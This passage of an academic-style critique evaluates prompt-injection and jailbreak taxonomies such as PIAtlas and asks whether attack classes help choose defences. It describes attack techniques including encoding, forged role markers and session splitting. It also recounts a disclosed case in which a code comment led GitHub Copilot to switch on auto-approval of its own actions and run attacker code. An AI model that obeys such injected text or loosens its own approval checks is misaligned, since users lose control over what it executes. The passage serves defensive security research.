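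The mapping can also erase distinctions. All eight of the forum communities that Rao and colleagues mention from Shen and colleagues' study become pragmatic.

Rao and colleagues are unclear about where the three security classes come from. They write that Mozes and colleagues, in a 2023 survey, drew an analogy with computer security and came up with obfuscation, code injection and virtualisation. These are the classes in Kang and colleagues' paper of February 2023, which Rao and colleagues cite elsewhere but not here. Readers could mistake the survey for independent support for the three classes, when it may only describe Kang and colleagues' work.

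Damianakis and Psounis attempted a much larger mapping. They extracted 1,488 categories from 44 schemes and placed 779 of them, or 52%, in at least one of their six classes. They set aside the other 709 because those describe things such as the attacker's goal rather than how the text is built.

PIAtlas merges and splits classes from earlier taxonomies. It groups two of Kang and colleagues' three classes under obfuscation and divides Rao and colleagues' pragmatic level among four of its six classes. Wei and colleagues' individual methods also fit into PIAtlas, but it has no class for either of their two causes.

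The mapping helps identify what earlier researchers overlooked. Only eight of the 29 schemes in the paper's main comparison have a category that names structural spoofing, such as forged role markers, although most of the LLMail-Inject sample contains it. This gap is worth knowing about even if six is the wrong number of classes.

Damianakis and Psounis fit all 1,488 categories into six classes, which they regard as evidence, though not proof, that six are enough. But a scheme with only one class, "text that influences the model", would also cover every category.

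Some of the placements are also loose. Damianakis and Psounis put an earlier scheme's "logical reasoning" category under social engineering, although the scheme's source gave no example of it. They describe their placement of another category, "superior model", as the closest match to a vague definition. They did the mapping themselves, so it doesn't show whether others would place the categories the same way.

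A harder test would be to fix the six definitions, collect attacks that appear afterwards, and have outside labellers classify them, with "none of these" as an option. If the labellers rarely chose that option and mostly agreed with one another, that would be better evidence of coverage. But the one-class scheme would still pass, so knowing an attack's class would also have to help predict something useful, such as which defences work against it.

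### Whether a class points to a defence

Landwehr and colleagues recorded whether flaws were accidental or malicious partly to help people choose a response. If most flaws were accidental, more code review and testing might be reasonably effective. If most of the serious ones were malicious, it might make more sense to hire more trustworthy programmers.

Damianakis and Psounis make a similar connection by pairing each class with defences. For the encoded request in a fictional scene, these would be decoding text before checking it and training the model to behave the same way in any scenario. Both are reasonable to try, but the labels don't show whether a developer needs both. A filter that has decoded the text might recognise the harmful request despite the story, or the story might mislead it.

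Attacks in the same class can also need different defences. PIAtlas divides obfuscation into eight techniques, and a filter that decodes ciphers, for example, does not stop attacks that use synonyms. A developer would therefore learn more from an attack's technique than from its class, though technique labels are less reliable.

Hong and colleagues' warning that labels alone don't establish causes also applies to PIAtlas. An attack may contain obfuscated text but succeed for another reason, perhaps because the model would have answered the request without the obfuscation. The link between classes and defences is also partly a result of the scheme's rules rather than a finding, since Damianakis and Psounis would add a new class only if it had its own defence.

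The available measurements suggest that an attack's class only weakly predicts how well a defence will work against it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the same safety reminder stopped nearly all of a persuasion attack's successes on one model and almost none on another.

Hong and colleagues' published answers could support a more direct test. A researcher could predict how much a defence would reduce each attack's success rate, first from the results for other attacks in the same class and then from those for all other attacks. If the predictions based on class were no more accurate, the classes would not help in choosing a defence. The result would be rough because each class contains so few attacks.

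An effective defence sometimes has little to do with the class a taxonomy gives an attack. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A plain instruction in a source-code comment could make the assistant turn on a setting that approved its actions automatically, which allowed an attacker to run code. PIAtlas classifies the text as instruction manipulation and suggests training or monitoring the model as defences. A developer could instead prevent the assistant from changing its own approval setting, which would work however the attacker worded the instruction.

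Classes are more reliable for ruling out defences. For example, a filter that can't decode ciphers won't detect an encoded request, and one that checks one session at a time will miss session splitting.
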